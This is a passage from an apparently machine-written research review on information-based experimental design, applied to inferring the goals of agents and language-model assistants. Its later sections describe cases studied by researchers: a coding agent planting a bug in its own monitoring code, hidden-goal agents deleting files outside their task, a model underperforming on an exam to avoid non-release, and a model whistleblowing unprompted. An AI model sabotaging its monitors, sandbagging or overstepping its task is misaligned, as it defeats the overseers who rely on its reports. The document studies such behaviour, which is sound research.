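If the batch is too small for step 1, she can keep a running total and give the neglected tests priority in the next batch. Bıyık and colleagues face a similar rounding problem when they search for the most probable batch. They let each test enter the batch by a fraction, fix the test with the largest fraction in the batch, and recalculate the rest. She could do the same with a design measure.

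### What waiting for results buys

Choosing tests one at a time takes fewer runs than choosing them all at once, but more waiting. Suppose the investigator is using test B to tell a coin-seeker from an end-seeker, and each run takes an hour. If she stops when one goal leads by two results, she needs 2.4 runs on average and is wrong 1.2% of the time. A single batch needs five runs to be that accurate but finishes in one hour. Running B in pairs adds no runs, because neither goal can lead by two after an odd number of runs, and it cuts the average wait to 1.2 hours.

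With more goals, earlier results can also change which test to run next. The table below gives the chance that she names the right goal out of three after four runs, using only levels P and R, each now 90% reliable. She chooses the level for each run by expected information gain.

| Plan | Rounds of waiting | Right goal named |
|---|---|---|
| P twice and R twice, all at once | 1 | 86% |
| Two batches of two | 2 | 91% |
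| One run at a time | 4 | 93% |

Splitting the tests into two batches recovers most of what is lost by choosing them all at once. Image experiments suggest making the early batches the smallest. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues froze the scores at some point in training and kept choosing images by them. When they froze the scores after 20 labels, the network matched one-at-a-time choice for only about 20 more labels, compared with 50 more when they froze them after 120. In the investigator's case, early results are also the most likely to change which goals are still plausible.

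Sometimes the delay comes from calculating the next test instead of running it. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, mention that people in an earlier study complained about how slowly a robot produced its questions. Generating questions in batches shortens the wait and lets several people answer at once, but later questions in a batch can't use the answers to earlier ones.

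### Batches in language-model evaluation

Evaluators of language models face the same choice, although they usually want to estimate a score rather than identify a goal. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient evaluation. It finds that adaptive methods choose the most informative tests, but they add waiting time and give each model a different series of tests, which makes models harder to compare. Some intermediate methods first run a small probe of the model, then choose one fixed batch to suit it.

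*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers both kinds of test for safety benchmarks. One of its fixed subsets consists of the questions with the highest total Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a question measures a model's ability. Choosing the highest-scoring questions is easier to defend here than when the tests must distinguish between goals on a list, because Fisher information adds up over independent answers if each model has a single ability, while information gains about goals don't add up.

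*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of batches with single tests. It estimates a model's score on a full benchmark from a subset of questions chosen by information gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average error with right-or-wrong scoring was 61.5 when the method chose one question at a time, 62.1 when it chose two, and 66.4 when questions were chosen at random. These figures are for models similar in performance to those already tested. Batches of five also did about as well as single questions.

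This is weaker evidence for batches of goal tests than it seems. Cordero Encinar and colleagues model scores as Gaussian, and in their model the remaining uncertainty depends on which questions the evaluator has asked, not on the answers. The answers therefore can't change which question is best to ask next, except through occasional updates to the model's settings, so the evaluator gains little by waiting for them. Someone testing for goals does gain by waiting, as the results for levels P and R show.

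## Results from discriminating models of human choice

The people psychologists and economists test choose noisily, differ in competence, and may follow a rule that no theorist has written down. By 1996, El-Gamal and Palfrey were using an information criterion to design economic games for such people.

A researcher who simulates choosers knows which model produced the data, so she can count how often she identifies the right one. This isn't possible with real people, as in the live risky-choice experiment by Golovin, Krause and Ray, so studies of real people report other measures, such as how confident the final beliefs are or how well the winning model predicts new choices. High confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the two kinds of evidence need to be weighed separately.

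### Adaptive design optimization

Cavagnaro, Myung, Pitt and Kujala proposed adaptive design optimization (ADO) in 2010. It applies expected information gain to models with unknown parameters:

1. Give each model a probability and give its parameters a prior.
2. For each available stimulus, use parameter values drawn from each model's prior to simulate what a person would do.
3. Score the stimulus by how much the response should reveal about which model is true.
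4. Run the stimulus with the highest score and record the response.
5. Update the model probabilities and the parameter distributions, then return to step 2.

Their example was memory retention, with the same two forgetting curves that Sloman and colleagues compared. Recall after x seconds is a(x + 1)^(−b) in the power model and a·e^(−bx) in the exponential model. Suppose, using invented values, that a = 0.9 in both models, b = 0.4 in the power model and 0.1 in the exponential model, and the two models are equally probable.

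| Delay | Recall under the power model | Recall under the exponential model | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.017 |
| 10 seconds | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.0002 |
| 40 seconds | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.075 |

If the parameters were known, the researcher would always choose the 40-second delay. But an exponential model with b = 0.037 also predicts 20% recall after 40 seconds. Allowing for that value makes a 5-second delay useful, because this model of slower forgetting predicts 75% recall at 5 seconds and the power model predicts 44%. Updating the parameters in step 5 leads her to alternate between long and short delays, much as T-optimality led to a control level for the jumping agent.

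Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023), in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, report that researchers have since applied ADO successfully to memory and decision-making. They also describe how Kim and colleagues combined ADO with a hierarchical model to give the parameters richer priors. Such priors could reduce the errors that Sloman and colleagues traced to misleading priors.

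ADO needs a formula for the probability of each response, but many models of behavior can only simulate responses. Aushev and colleagues built BOSMOS, a method for such models. It represents current beliefs as a set of simulated people, each with a model and parameter values, and uses their simulated responses to estimate the expected information gain.

BOSMOS measures this gain over the model and its parameters together, so it has the same fault as Borth's total-entropy criterion. It could favor the 10-second delay even though that delay hardly separates the two forgetting models.

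Aushev and colleagues tested BOSMOS on memory retention, signal detection and risky choice, using only simulated people. It was about as accurate as existing methods that use the formulas, as ADO does. Compared with other methods that don't need formulas, it cut computing time from an hour to less than a minute in most cases. That is fast enough to choose the next stimulus while a person waits, but the accuracy figures hold only for people who behave like one of the listed models.

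### An optimized game against the experts' choice

Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, compared a calculated design with what experts would have chosen. They used El-Gamal and Palfrey's Stop-Go game, which has two players and two possible states of the world. State a occurs with probability π, and only Player 1 learns which state has occurred. Player 1 can stop, which pays both players 1, or go. After a go, Player 2 chooses left or right:

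| State | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 to Player 2 | A to Player 1 |
| b | 2 to Player 1 | A to Player 2 |

The experimenter sets π and the top payout A, which can range from 2 to 6. There were three candidate models of how people play. In the first, both players follow the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. In the second, Player 2 ignores what Player 1's decision to go reveals about the state. In the third, players form expectations from their opponents' past play.

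Balietti and colleagues scored each setting by the KL divergence from the equilibrium model to the average of its two rivals. If the rivals are weighted equally and one behaves exactly like the equilibrium model, averaging them keeps the score from exceeding 1 bit, however many people play. A large experiment therefore has to separate the equilibrium model from both rivals to score well. But separating the rivals from each other does not in itself raise the score.

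Computing it exactly was infeasible because five pairs playing three rounds can produce about 35 trillion datasets. Balietti and colleagues instead simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting they examined and used a search algorithm to skip unpromising settings. This took less than an hour on a laptop, whereas an exact search for a two-player version had taken about 72 hours on a computing cluster.

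The best setting was π = 0.5 with A just above 2, the lowest payout allowed. This result shows a weakness of the criterion. Under the second model, a Player 2 who judges the odds correctly and makes no mistakes chooses at random if A is exactly 2 but always goes right if A is 2.001. No real player would notice that difference in payout. Balietti and colleagues therefore ran the game with A = 2, but a less careful experimenter could have expected real players to switch as abruptly as the model does.

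They then wrote to 811 researchers, mostly in economics and behavioral science, and asked which setting would best separate the models. Only 55 finished the survey. They agreed little with one another, and their median confidence was 2 out of 5. The most common answer was π = 0.5 and A = 6, the right probability with the most expensive payout.

Balietti and colleagues ran five settings on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The models' likelihoods differed most at the calculated optimum and at A = 3.33 with π = 0.5, which El-Gamal and Palfrey had used. At the experts' setting, the model based on opponents' past play fitted best, although the equilibrium model fitted best overall.

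The calculation therefore did better than the experts' most common guess, but not clearly better than an existing design. Balietti and colleagues don't say how many players it saved. The experts had a median of 11 minutes and no simulations, so the comparison doesn't show how well a careful designer would do.

In a later analysis, Balietti and colleagues added a fourth model, in which players repeat actions that have worked well, and it outperformed the other three in all five settings. The optimized game had favored the equilibrium model only because the better model had not yet been included. The same setting remained optimal with four models, so they didn't need a new game to discover this.

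### Bandit tasks with simulated and real people

In a bandit task, a person repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm pays off with a probability the person has to discover. Researchers use it to study how people balance trying new arms against sticking with good ones. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition*, designed such tasks to tell three models apart:

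- **Win-stay.** People tend to repeat a choice that paid off, and otherwise pick another arm according to how likely it is to be the best.
- **Sticky-greedy.** People usually pick the arm with the best record and sometimes pick at random, with an added tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice.
- **Latent-state.** People switch between a state of exploring and a state of exploiting what they know.

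None of these models has a usable formula for the probability of a whole series of choices. Valentin and colleagues therefore trained a neural network T on simulated data to estimate a lower bound on the expected information gain:

Gain ≥ E[T(m, y)] − E′[e^(T(m, y) − 1)]

Here m is a model and y is a person's series of choices and rewards. The first average is over matched pairs, where m produced y, and the second is over mismatched pairs, where m and y come from separate draws. Training raises the network's output T for matched pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones, which raises the bound toward the true gain, measured in natural units. Apart from estimation errors, a high value of this bound guarantees a high gain, unlike a high value of the Box–Hill bound. The fully trained network also gives the posterior, which is the prior multiplied by e^(T − 1).

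The task had two blocks of 30 choices among three arms. The best payoff probabilities were 0, 0 and 0.6 in one block and 1, 1 and 0 in the other. Earlier experiments mostly used middling probabilities. Arms that always or never pay remove luck from the rewards, so a person's habits show more clearly. For example, someone who keeps switching between two arms that always pay is avoiding repetition rather than reacting to a loss.

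Valentin and colleagues summarized the simulations in confusion matrices, which show how often the analysis gave each of the three answers for data from each model. The optimized task identified the right model considerably more often than baseline tasks with randomly drawn probabilities.

In *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 326 people, randomly assigned to the optimized task or to one of ten baseline tasks. The optimized task tended to leave less uncertainty about which model fitted each person, so this part of the gain held with real people. However, the two groups' results also differed on which models fitted.

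| Best-fitting model | Optimized task (166 people) | Baseline tasks (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | 37% | 36% |
| Sticky-greedy | 45% | 14% |
| Latent-state | 18% | 51% |

If random assignment made the groups alike, as it should have, at least about a third of people would have been labeled differently had they done the other group's task. A criterion that rewards low uncertainty can't show which label is right.

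One explanation, suggested by Valentin and colleagues, is that people's strategies may depend on how reliable the rewards are. If so, the optimized task measures how people behave in an unusual environment, and investigators who use it would have to check that the results also hold in ordinary ones.

The baseline tasks may instead have mislabeled people. If 45% of people are sticky-greedy and the baseline tasks label 70% of those as latent-state, the baseline group would show about 14% sticky-greedy and 50% latent-state, almost exactly the shares in the table. The 70% is invented, but researchers can test this explanation using each task's confusion matrix, which gives how often each model is mistaken for another in that task. They can then look for a single mix of models that would produce the observed shares in both groups. If none does, mislabeling can't be the whole explanation.

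Valentin and colleagues fixed the two blocks in advance instead of adapting them to each response. They warn that a wrong model may do more harm when every choice of stimulus depends on it, and that people may notice the adaptation and change their behavior. People may also carry what they learn from one block into the next. Restarting an agent before every run avoids this carry-over, but a wrong model could still do harm.

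### How many questions adaptation saves

Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, measured the saving directly in two experiments with 200 participants. The first estimated each person's knowledge from trivia questions. After every answer, a computer updated its estimates of the person's ability and the questions' difficulty, then asked the question with the highest expected information gain. It stopped when no question's expected gain was high enough.

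People answered 9.9 questions on average, a third fewer than the full set of 15. To check how much information this lost, Gautheron and colleagues replayed the procedure on the recorded answers of people who had answered all 15. It kept 96% of the information with 37% fewer questions. Asking the same total number of randomly chosen questions gave less information. The stopping rule and the choice of questions therefore both contributed, though the reported figures don't separate the two effects.

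The first participants had to answer almost every question because nobody yet knew how hard the questions were. An investigator who tests many similar agents could expect the same pattern, with shorter tests only after the early agents have shown how each level works.

Estimating one ability is easier than telling rival models apart, because every sensible question gives some information about ability. The saving of about a third was measured on that easier task, so it is only a rough guide for goals. But it comes from real answers, and the replay method also suits agents. An investigator who has recorded many runs at every level can compare criteria on those recordings without running anything new.

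The second experiment is closer to choosing a test. Gautheron and colleagues looked for the history question that best separates people with and without a college education, asking each person only five of 15 questions. They chose questions by expected information gain plus a small bonus for questions that already seemed to separate the groups. In 300 replays per setting, this found the best question up to three times as often as an even allocation of questions did. Too large a bonus makes the procedure settle early on a poor question.

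An investigator could use the same method on agents whose goals she already knows. With several known coin-seekers and end-seekers, she could search for the level that best separates them and learn the action probabilities during the search, instead of guessing them as in test D.

Gautheron and colleagues also recommend recording the model's predicted probability of each outcome before the outcome is known. If outcomes assigned a 90% probability happen only 60% of the time, something in the model is wrong, even if the posterior is narrow.

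### Automated experimenters

Recent systems automate writing the rival models as well as choosing the experiments. Prystawski and colleagues (2026), in *auto-psych*, used AI agents to propose models of how people judge whether a series of coin flips looks random, and tested them on 40 online participants per round. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the system selects stimuli by exact expected information gain over the current list of models, and the resulting theories reportedly fit human data better than published ones.

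*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, in which two language-model agents each defend a theory of how people choose between products rated by experts of differing reliability. Each agent proposes an experiment in which its theory should beat the other, along with a way to measure the difference. The system simulates both theories and runs the first proposal whose measure would distinguish them with 25 participants at a significance level of 0.01. If no proposal meets this criterion, it runs the last one attempted.

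This procedure looks for a good enough experiment rather than the best one. An experiment with 25 people making about 96 choices each yields about 2,400 choices, so the exact ranking of experiments matters less than it would with a handful of runs.

When the true strategy in a simulation was a standard one missing from the starting pair, AutoCog came close to reproducing its choices within five cycles. More unusual strategies, such as going against most of the experts, took up to 20 cycles. Jagadish and colleagues attribute this to the language models' bias toward familiar theories. An investigator who asks a language model to list an agent's possible goals should expect the same bias.

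They then ran AutoCog on 250 people over five cycles. The best theory at the end gave the ratings nonlinear weights. Across the run's ten experiments, its predictions of the share of people choosing each option had a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points. On data from an older study that the system hadn't used, the error was about 19 points, against 23 for the best standard theory. The advantage carried over to new people, but it was much smaller than the fit to the system's own experiments suggests.

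A second run, with finer-grained ratings, produced a theory in which an extra point counts for less when the ratings are already high. Jagadish and colleagues registered its predictions in advance and tested them on new participants:

- Where the new theory and a standard one predicted opposite choices, people followed the new theory about 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the standard theory.
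- People preferred a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale to an equal advantage at the high end 58% of the time.
- Shifting both products' ratings upward reduced a preference from 77.4% to 74.5%. This was significant only on a one-sided test.

The preregistered study is the strongest evidence that a loop of this kind can find something true about real people, because the theories at least had to predict choices that nobody had seen. A theory can have a high posterior probability without being tested this way. But these results compare theories with one another, so they can't show how much of the success came from choosing discriminating experiments and how much from having a better theory to test.

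## Scoring tests when the agent answers in free text

Every test so far has ended in something the investigator can count, such as a trip to the coin or a left turn, but a language model answers in paragraphs. Suppose she suspects that a language-model assistant's goal is either to give users correct information (the accuracy goal) or to win their approval (the approval goal). In her test, a user proudly shares a business plan with the costs added up wrongly and asks for feedback. If she runs the test twenty times, she will probably get twenty different texts. All the criteria require the probability of each outcome under each goal, which she can't estimate for a text she has seen only once.

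### Why varied wording looks informative

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so in principle the tester could compute the entropy of its replies. But most of that entropy comes from wording. A hundred-word reply might have 150 bits of entropy under either goal, while knowing the goal can remove at most 1 bit. If she picks the test with the least predictable reply, she will ask for a poem about the sea rather than a business plan, even if the business plan would better separate the goals. Subtracting the average entropy within each goal corrects this in theory, but a 1% error in either figure is 1.5 bits, which is more than the largest possible value of the quantity she wants to measure.

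Estimating information gain by counting sampled texts also fails. Suppose she tells a language model to play an assistant with each goal and collects twenty replies per goal, all different. Each reply then appears under only one goal and seems to identify it, so the estimated information gain is 1 bit for every test, including the poem.

### Sorting replies into categories

The usual solution is to have a judge, often another language model, sort the replies into a few categories. The investigator then needs only the probability of each category. For the business plan, she might use three, with these invented probabilities:

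| Reply | Accuracy goal | Approval goal |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the mistake | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Praises the plan, then mentions the mistake | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't mention the mistake | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With equal priors, this coding has an expected information gain of 0.286 bits. If the judge records only whether the reply mentions the mistake, the gain falls to 0.214 bits.

Merging reply categories can never raise the expected information gain. The posterior after a merged category is a weighted average of the posteriors after the replies in it, and the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. Merging loses no information if the merged replies all favor the same goal by the same factor, as two wordings of one refusal probably do. Categories should therefore follow the differences that the goals predict. Coding replies only by length, for example, may lose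 all the information they carry about the goal.

Judges also make mistakes. If a test separates two goals as well as test B, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a judge that mislabels one reply in ten at random cuts the information gain from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. Two judges that agree may still share a bias. In *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a study of automated auditing, two models scored whether a behavior appeared in a transcript, and their agreement was almost perfect on a standard scale, but that doesn't show that their scores were right.

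A judge's bias in one direction, such as the default to ordinary error in *Scheming in the wild*, does more harm if the investigator doesn't know about it. Suppose an agent with a hidden goal acts suspiciously in 90% of runs and a merely clumsy one in 10%, and the judge clears 40% of the suspicious runs from either agent. A cleared run then favors the clumsy agent by only about 2 to 1, but an investigator who ignores the judge's leniency would calculate 9 to 1. It's safer to have the judge record what the agent did, such as whether it deleted a file outside its task, and then use Bayes' rule to infer the motive.

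She can also derive the categories from the replies instead of fixing them in advance. A language model compares sampled replies and groups two of them if each implies the other, and each group's share of the replies serves as its probability. This method tends to overstate the gain. If replies fall into ten equally common groups under both goals, the true gain is zero, but with twenty replies per goal the estimate still averages about 0.20 bits, more than the true gain of test D. The error grows with the number of groups, so varied wording again looks informative. She can estimate the error by shuffling the goal labels among the replies many times and averaging the recomputed gains, then subtract it from the original estimate.

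### Training a classifier to guess the goal

Instead of defining categories, the investigator can train a classifier on simulated replies to guess which goal produced each one, then prefer the tests on which it guesses best. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* develops this approach for models that can generate data but have no usable formula for its probability:

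1. For a proposed test, simulate outcomes under every hypothesis.
2. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to name the hypothesis from the outcome.
3. Simulate new outcomes and measure how often the classifier is wrong.
4. Repeat for other tests and keep the one with the lowest error.

Step 3 needs new outcomes because a classifier can memorize the ones it trained on. The paper chooses the days on which to count infected individuals, in a population of 50, to tell apart four models of how the infection spreads. With five counts, scoring trees on their own training data gave a design with no day later than 4.25. Scoring them on new simulations gave a design with four of the five counts on day 4 or later. On new data, a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) picked the wrong model 54.7% of the time with the first design and 51.2% with the second. Evenly spaced days gave an error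 of 55.1%, so scoring on the training data lost almost all the benefit of choosing the days. The risk is greater with text because nearly every reply is unique, so a flexible classifier can memorize them all, and every test would then appear to have zero error.

The paper prefers the error rate to the log loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave to the true hypothesis. The error rate depends only on whether the classifier ranks the true hypothesis first, so crude probabilities do little harm. In the infection example, the two measures led to similar designs. But a test that shifts the odds without changing the leading goal doesn't lower the error rate after one run, and its value of information is zero.

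Log loss does give that credit, and it has a useful relation to information gain. On new replies, a classifier's expected log loss equals the uncertainty that would remain after perfect updating, plus the average KL divergence from the correct posterior to the classifier's. That divergence is never negative, so:

Gain ≥ H(prior) − expected log loss on new replies

A high value on the right-hand side therefore guarantees a high gain, apart from sampling error. Valentin and colleagues trained a neural network on bandit tasks to maximize a related lower bound. Both bounds underestimate the gain from tests whose replies the network processes poorly, so they favor tests with obvious differences over tests with subtle ones. Decision trees work poorly with the log loss because a tree that assigns the true goal zero probability on even one new reply has an infinite loss.

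None of this checks whether the simulated replies are realistic. If a model told to seek approval gushes in a way that real approval-seeking assistants don't, the classifier will learn to spot gushing, and its low error on new simulations won't carry over to real assistants. To find out whether this has happened, the investigator needs at least a few real agents whose goals she knows.

### BED-LLM

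*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed application of expected information gain to language models. One language model asks questions and a second answers them. In the game of 20 Questions, the hidden quantity is the animal, celebrity or thing that the first model must identify. In a behavioral test, the hidden quantity would be the agent's goal, the question would be the test, and the answer would be the outcome.

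To compute the gain, the questioner needs joint probabilities of hypotheses and answers, and it can build them in two ways:

- **Prior–likelihood.** Take a hypothesis H, put it in the prompt, and read off the model's probability for each answer: P(H)·P(answer | H, question).
- **Data–estimation.** Generate an answer, put it in the prompt, and ask for the probability of each hypothesis: P(answer | question)·P(H | question, answer).

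Information gain can be computed from entropies over the answers or over the hypotheses. Bayes' rule makes the two equal for a perfectly consistent reasoner, but a language model gives different results. Choudhury and colleagues use the prior–likelihood version, which takes entropies over the answers. They reason that the model can sample sensible text of any complexity, but the entropy of its probabilities over complex text measures uncertainty poorly, so the method should take entropies over whichever is simpler, the answers or the hypotheses. In 20 Questions, the answers are simpler because they are only yes or no, while the hypotheses are almost unlimited.

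For each turn, the method works like this:

1. The model proposes a varied batch of hypotheses. It discards any that gave too low a probability to an earlier answer, removes duplicates, and treats the rest as equally probable.
2. It proposes a set of multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, it computes the probability of every answer under every hypothesis, and from these the expected information gain.
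4. It asks the question with the highest result and adds the answer to the record.

Earlier methods for language models assumed that the hypothesis fixes the answer, so in effect they used uncertainty sampling. In the paper's example, the hidden person could be anyone from Barack Obama to Elvis Presley. Those methods would have scored "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" about the same as "Is this person European?", but the first question has an expected information gain of 0.01 bits and the second has 0.80 bits.

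Choudhury and colleagues ran the game with six language models on three sets of 100 targets. The table gives the percentage of targets that GPT-4o found within 20 questions, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a good question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Same, with written reasoning first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Split the hypotheses most evenly | 83 | 63 | 40 |
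| BED-LLM, answer entropy only | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM, data–estimation | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM, no filtering of hypotheses | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM, model picks the question by judgment | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM in full | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Across all six models, the full method beat direct prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points. It beat answer entropy alone in all 18 combinations of model and target set, by an average of 13 points. The fifth and sixth methods in the table show the risk of relying on a language model's own judgment of the evidence. Without filtering, GPT-4o kept proposing animals that contradicted earlier answers and did worse than with no method.

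A second task was closer to inferring a goal. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions to infer a hidden paragraph describing someone's taste in films, then recommended ten films. Across 200 profiles, BED-LLM led to better-rated recommendations than direct prompting, while choosing questions by answer entropy alone brought no improvement. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the answerer were different kinds of model, which is also the investigator's situation.

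The method's filter suits questions with definite answers, but it doesn't carry over to goal tests because it can discard true hypotheses when the policy is stochastic. In their reimplementation in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) discarded any hypothesis under which an observed answer had a probability below 0.2. In test B, an end-seeker goes to the coin one time in ten, and a single such run would permanently eliminate the correct goal. In test C, neither outcome falls below the threshold, so the two goals would stay equally probable after any number of runs. An investigator with a short list of goals should use Bayes' rule instead.

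The choice between the two ways of building the probabilities may also reverse, because an investigator of a language-model agent has a few goals and endlessly varied replies, the opposite of 20 Questions. By Choudhury and colleagues' reasoning, she should sample replies and take entropies over the goals. She can draw the replies from a model playing each goal in proportion to her current beliefs. She then needs a trustworthy probability for each goal given a reply, which could come from the trained classifier or from a language model that states its own probabilities.

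### Do language models weigh evidence well enough?

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested the second candidate on biology. They built 96,000 hypotheses from published data, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. For each one, they gave a model up to 16 related experimental results and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

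Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But their stated probabilities were so far off that neither model had a significantly lower squared error than a forecaster who always says 50%. Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a reward that is highest on average when the model states the true probability. The resulting model, Ibis0, was much better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were much closer to how often the hypotheses were true.

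They also measured how far each model's stated odds moved after each new result. Every model's odds moved too far, and those of untrained Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, moved about eight times as far as the results justified. Overreaction of that size would make a ranking of tests unreliable. For example, one outcome of test C should shift the odds from even to 1.5 to 1. If the shift is eight times as large on a logarithmic scale, the odds become about 26 to 1, and the apparent gain rises from 0.029 to 0.77 bits, not far below the 1 bit that test B would seem to give.

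In the next experiment, a model started with a hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, and chose which result to reveal first. To estimate the gain, Igoe and colleagues had one trained model invent a supportive and an unsupportive result for each experiment. Ibis0 then stated its probability for the hypothesis given each invented result, and how likely the experiment was to support the hypothesis.

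| How the model chose the first experiment | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 |
| Asked directly which to run, best of four models | at most 0.062 |
| Highest estimated gain, results drawn from training data | 0.131 |
| Highest estimated gain, results from the trained simulator | 0.155 |

Despite its better calibration, Ibis0 chose no better than the others when simply asked which experiment to run. Its probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate the gain from each experiment and choose the largest. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Igoe and colleagues measured information with a version of Ibis0, which favors a method that optimizes Ibis0's beliefs. Measured by how fast belief in the correct answer grew, the calculated choices needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random ones but only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5 choosing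 by judgment. In one of the three areas of biology, the best methods of each kind were tied. The experimental results were also short structured records, so an investigator would still have to check that a model can weigh a page of conversation.

### Training the questioner in advance

BED-LLM repeats its whole calculation for every question. Hartmann and colleagues moved this computation into training. They fine-tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 20 Questions, rewarding each question for its expected information gain and each game for a quick correct guess. They left out the information reward for the first half of training because the models rarely made specific guesses at first.

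On categories absent from training, the smaller model's success rate more than doubled, while the larger model's rose 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat the reimplemented BED-LLM in two of four comparisons and ran 25 to 36 times faster. Hartmann and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two rewards, so the gains can't all count as evidence for the information criterion. The skill transferred little to a medical interview benchmark, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger.

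Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate a small Bayesian program that always asks the question with the highest expected gain. The model learned to write down the program's beliefs as well as its questions. Its success rate on a puzzle about hidden logic circuits rose from 0 to 93%, and its average number of attempts in a word-guessing game fell from 32 to 3.4.

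Li and colleagues' comparisons of different teachers bear more directly on the choice of criterion. When students learned only the questions and final answers, those taught by the information-maximizing teacher solved 92% of the circuits, while those taught by a teacher that asked random questions solved 50%. More exact inference in the teacher mattered less, and on the circuits it lowered the student's success to 64%. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be noise. When they trained a student on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model.

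Neither kind of training seems worthwhile yet for an investigator studying a single agent. She can spend minutes choosing a test that takes an hour to run, and a questioner trained on puzzles may not produce useful questions about motives. All these tasks also had a fixed set of possible answers.

### How investigators test language-model agents now

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have used any of these criteria to choose tests of a language-model agent's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* finds "no established methodology" for reliably attributing goals to such agents. *From Personas to Intentions* similarly criticizes most existing methods for describing ordinary behavior or exploring it ad hoc instead of looking for evidence that separates rival motives.

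The most similar work is *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which adaptively chooses which prompt to rerun next. On benchmarks of agents, its greedy rule needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than an even allocation to estimate the overall result. Adaptive choice hardly helped on a benchmark of attempts to make a model misbehave, where the model responded to nearly all prompts in the same way. Because the rule is designed to measure how often a behavior occurs, it concentrates runs where that rate is most uncertain, even if every candidate goal predicts the same rate there.

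Automated auditing instead aims to find scenarios that bring out a behavior. One baseline in *BLOOM-WILT* runs each scenario several times and keeps the transcript that shows the behavior most strongly. This is a sensible way to learn whether a model ever does something, but it discards evidence about the model's goals. If one goal produces the behavior in 90% of runs and its rival in 10%, a single run has a gain of 0.531 bits. The strongest of ten runs almost always shows the behavior under the first goal and shows it 65% of the time under the second, so its gain is only 0.20 bits.

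Work on motives relies on changing one thing at a time. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, starts from a coding agent caught putting a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or just confused. In the protocol from *Model Incrimination*, part of the same project, the investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for possible motives. She then edits the environment to see which edits change the behavior.

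In one case, Kimi K2.5 often reported wrongdoing after an email about funding, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided whether each run counted as whistleblowing. When Kimi K2.5 justified its actions, it endorsed many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behavior most, although ethics wasn't the motive it cited most often. An investigator who scored its stated reasons as test outcomes would have ranked the motives wrongly.

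*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* draws its principles from building more than 20 such environments. The user's instructions should have one clear meaning, so that confusion can't explain the behavior, and the environment shouldn't nudge the model toward the behavior. The starting situation should also allow several explanations. By the criteria in the earlier sections, this makes the starting situation a bad test, like a CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end, so the motives can be separated only by editing it.

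The number of runs each edit needs depends on how much the predictions differ. One Anthropic pipeline first samples 30 responses to each prompt, and later tests claims that an edit to the prompt changes the model's behavior. If an investigator compares 30 responses before an edit with 30 after it, she will almost certainly notice a behavior that drops from 90% of responses to 10%. If it drops from 60% to 40%, a standard significance test will detect the change only about a third of the time.

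Investigators could score proposed edits with the criteria they already have, if they first wrote down what each motive predicts. Suppose a model does badly on an exam after reading that high scorers won't be released. It may be confused about what the user wants, or it may want to be released. The probabilities that it starts trying are invented:

| Edit | Starts trying if confused | Starts trying if it wants release | Gain in bits |
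|---|---|---|---|
| Say plainly that the user wants its best work | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Remove the remark about high scorers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

If the model starts trying after the first edit, the result favors the explanation that it had only been confused, but by just 1.6 to 1, because a model that wants release may also respond to a plain instruction. The second edit is nearly three times as informative, and a judge would only have to record whether the model tried.
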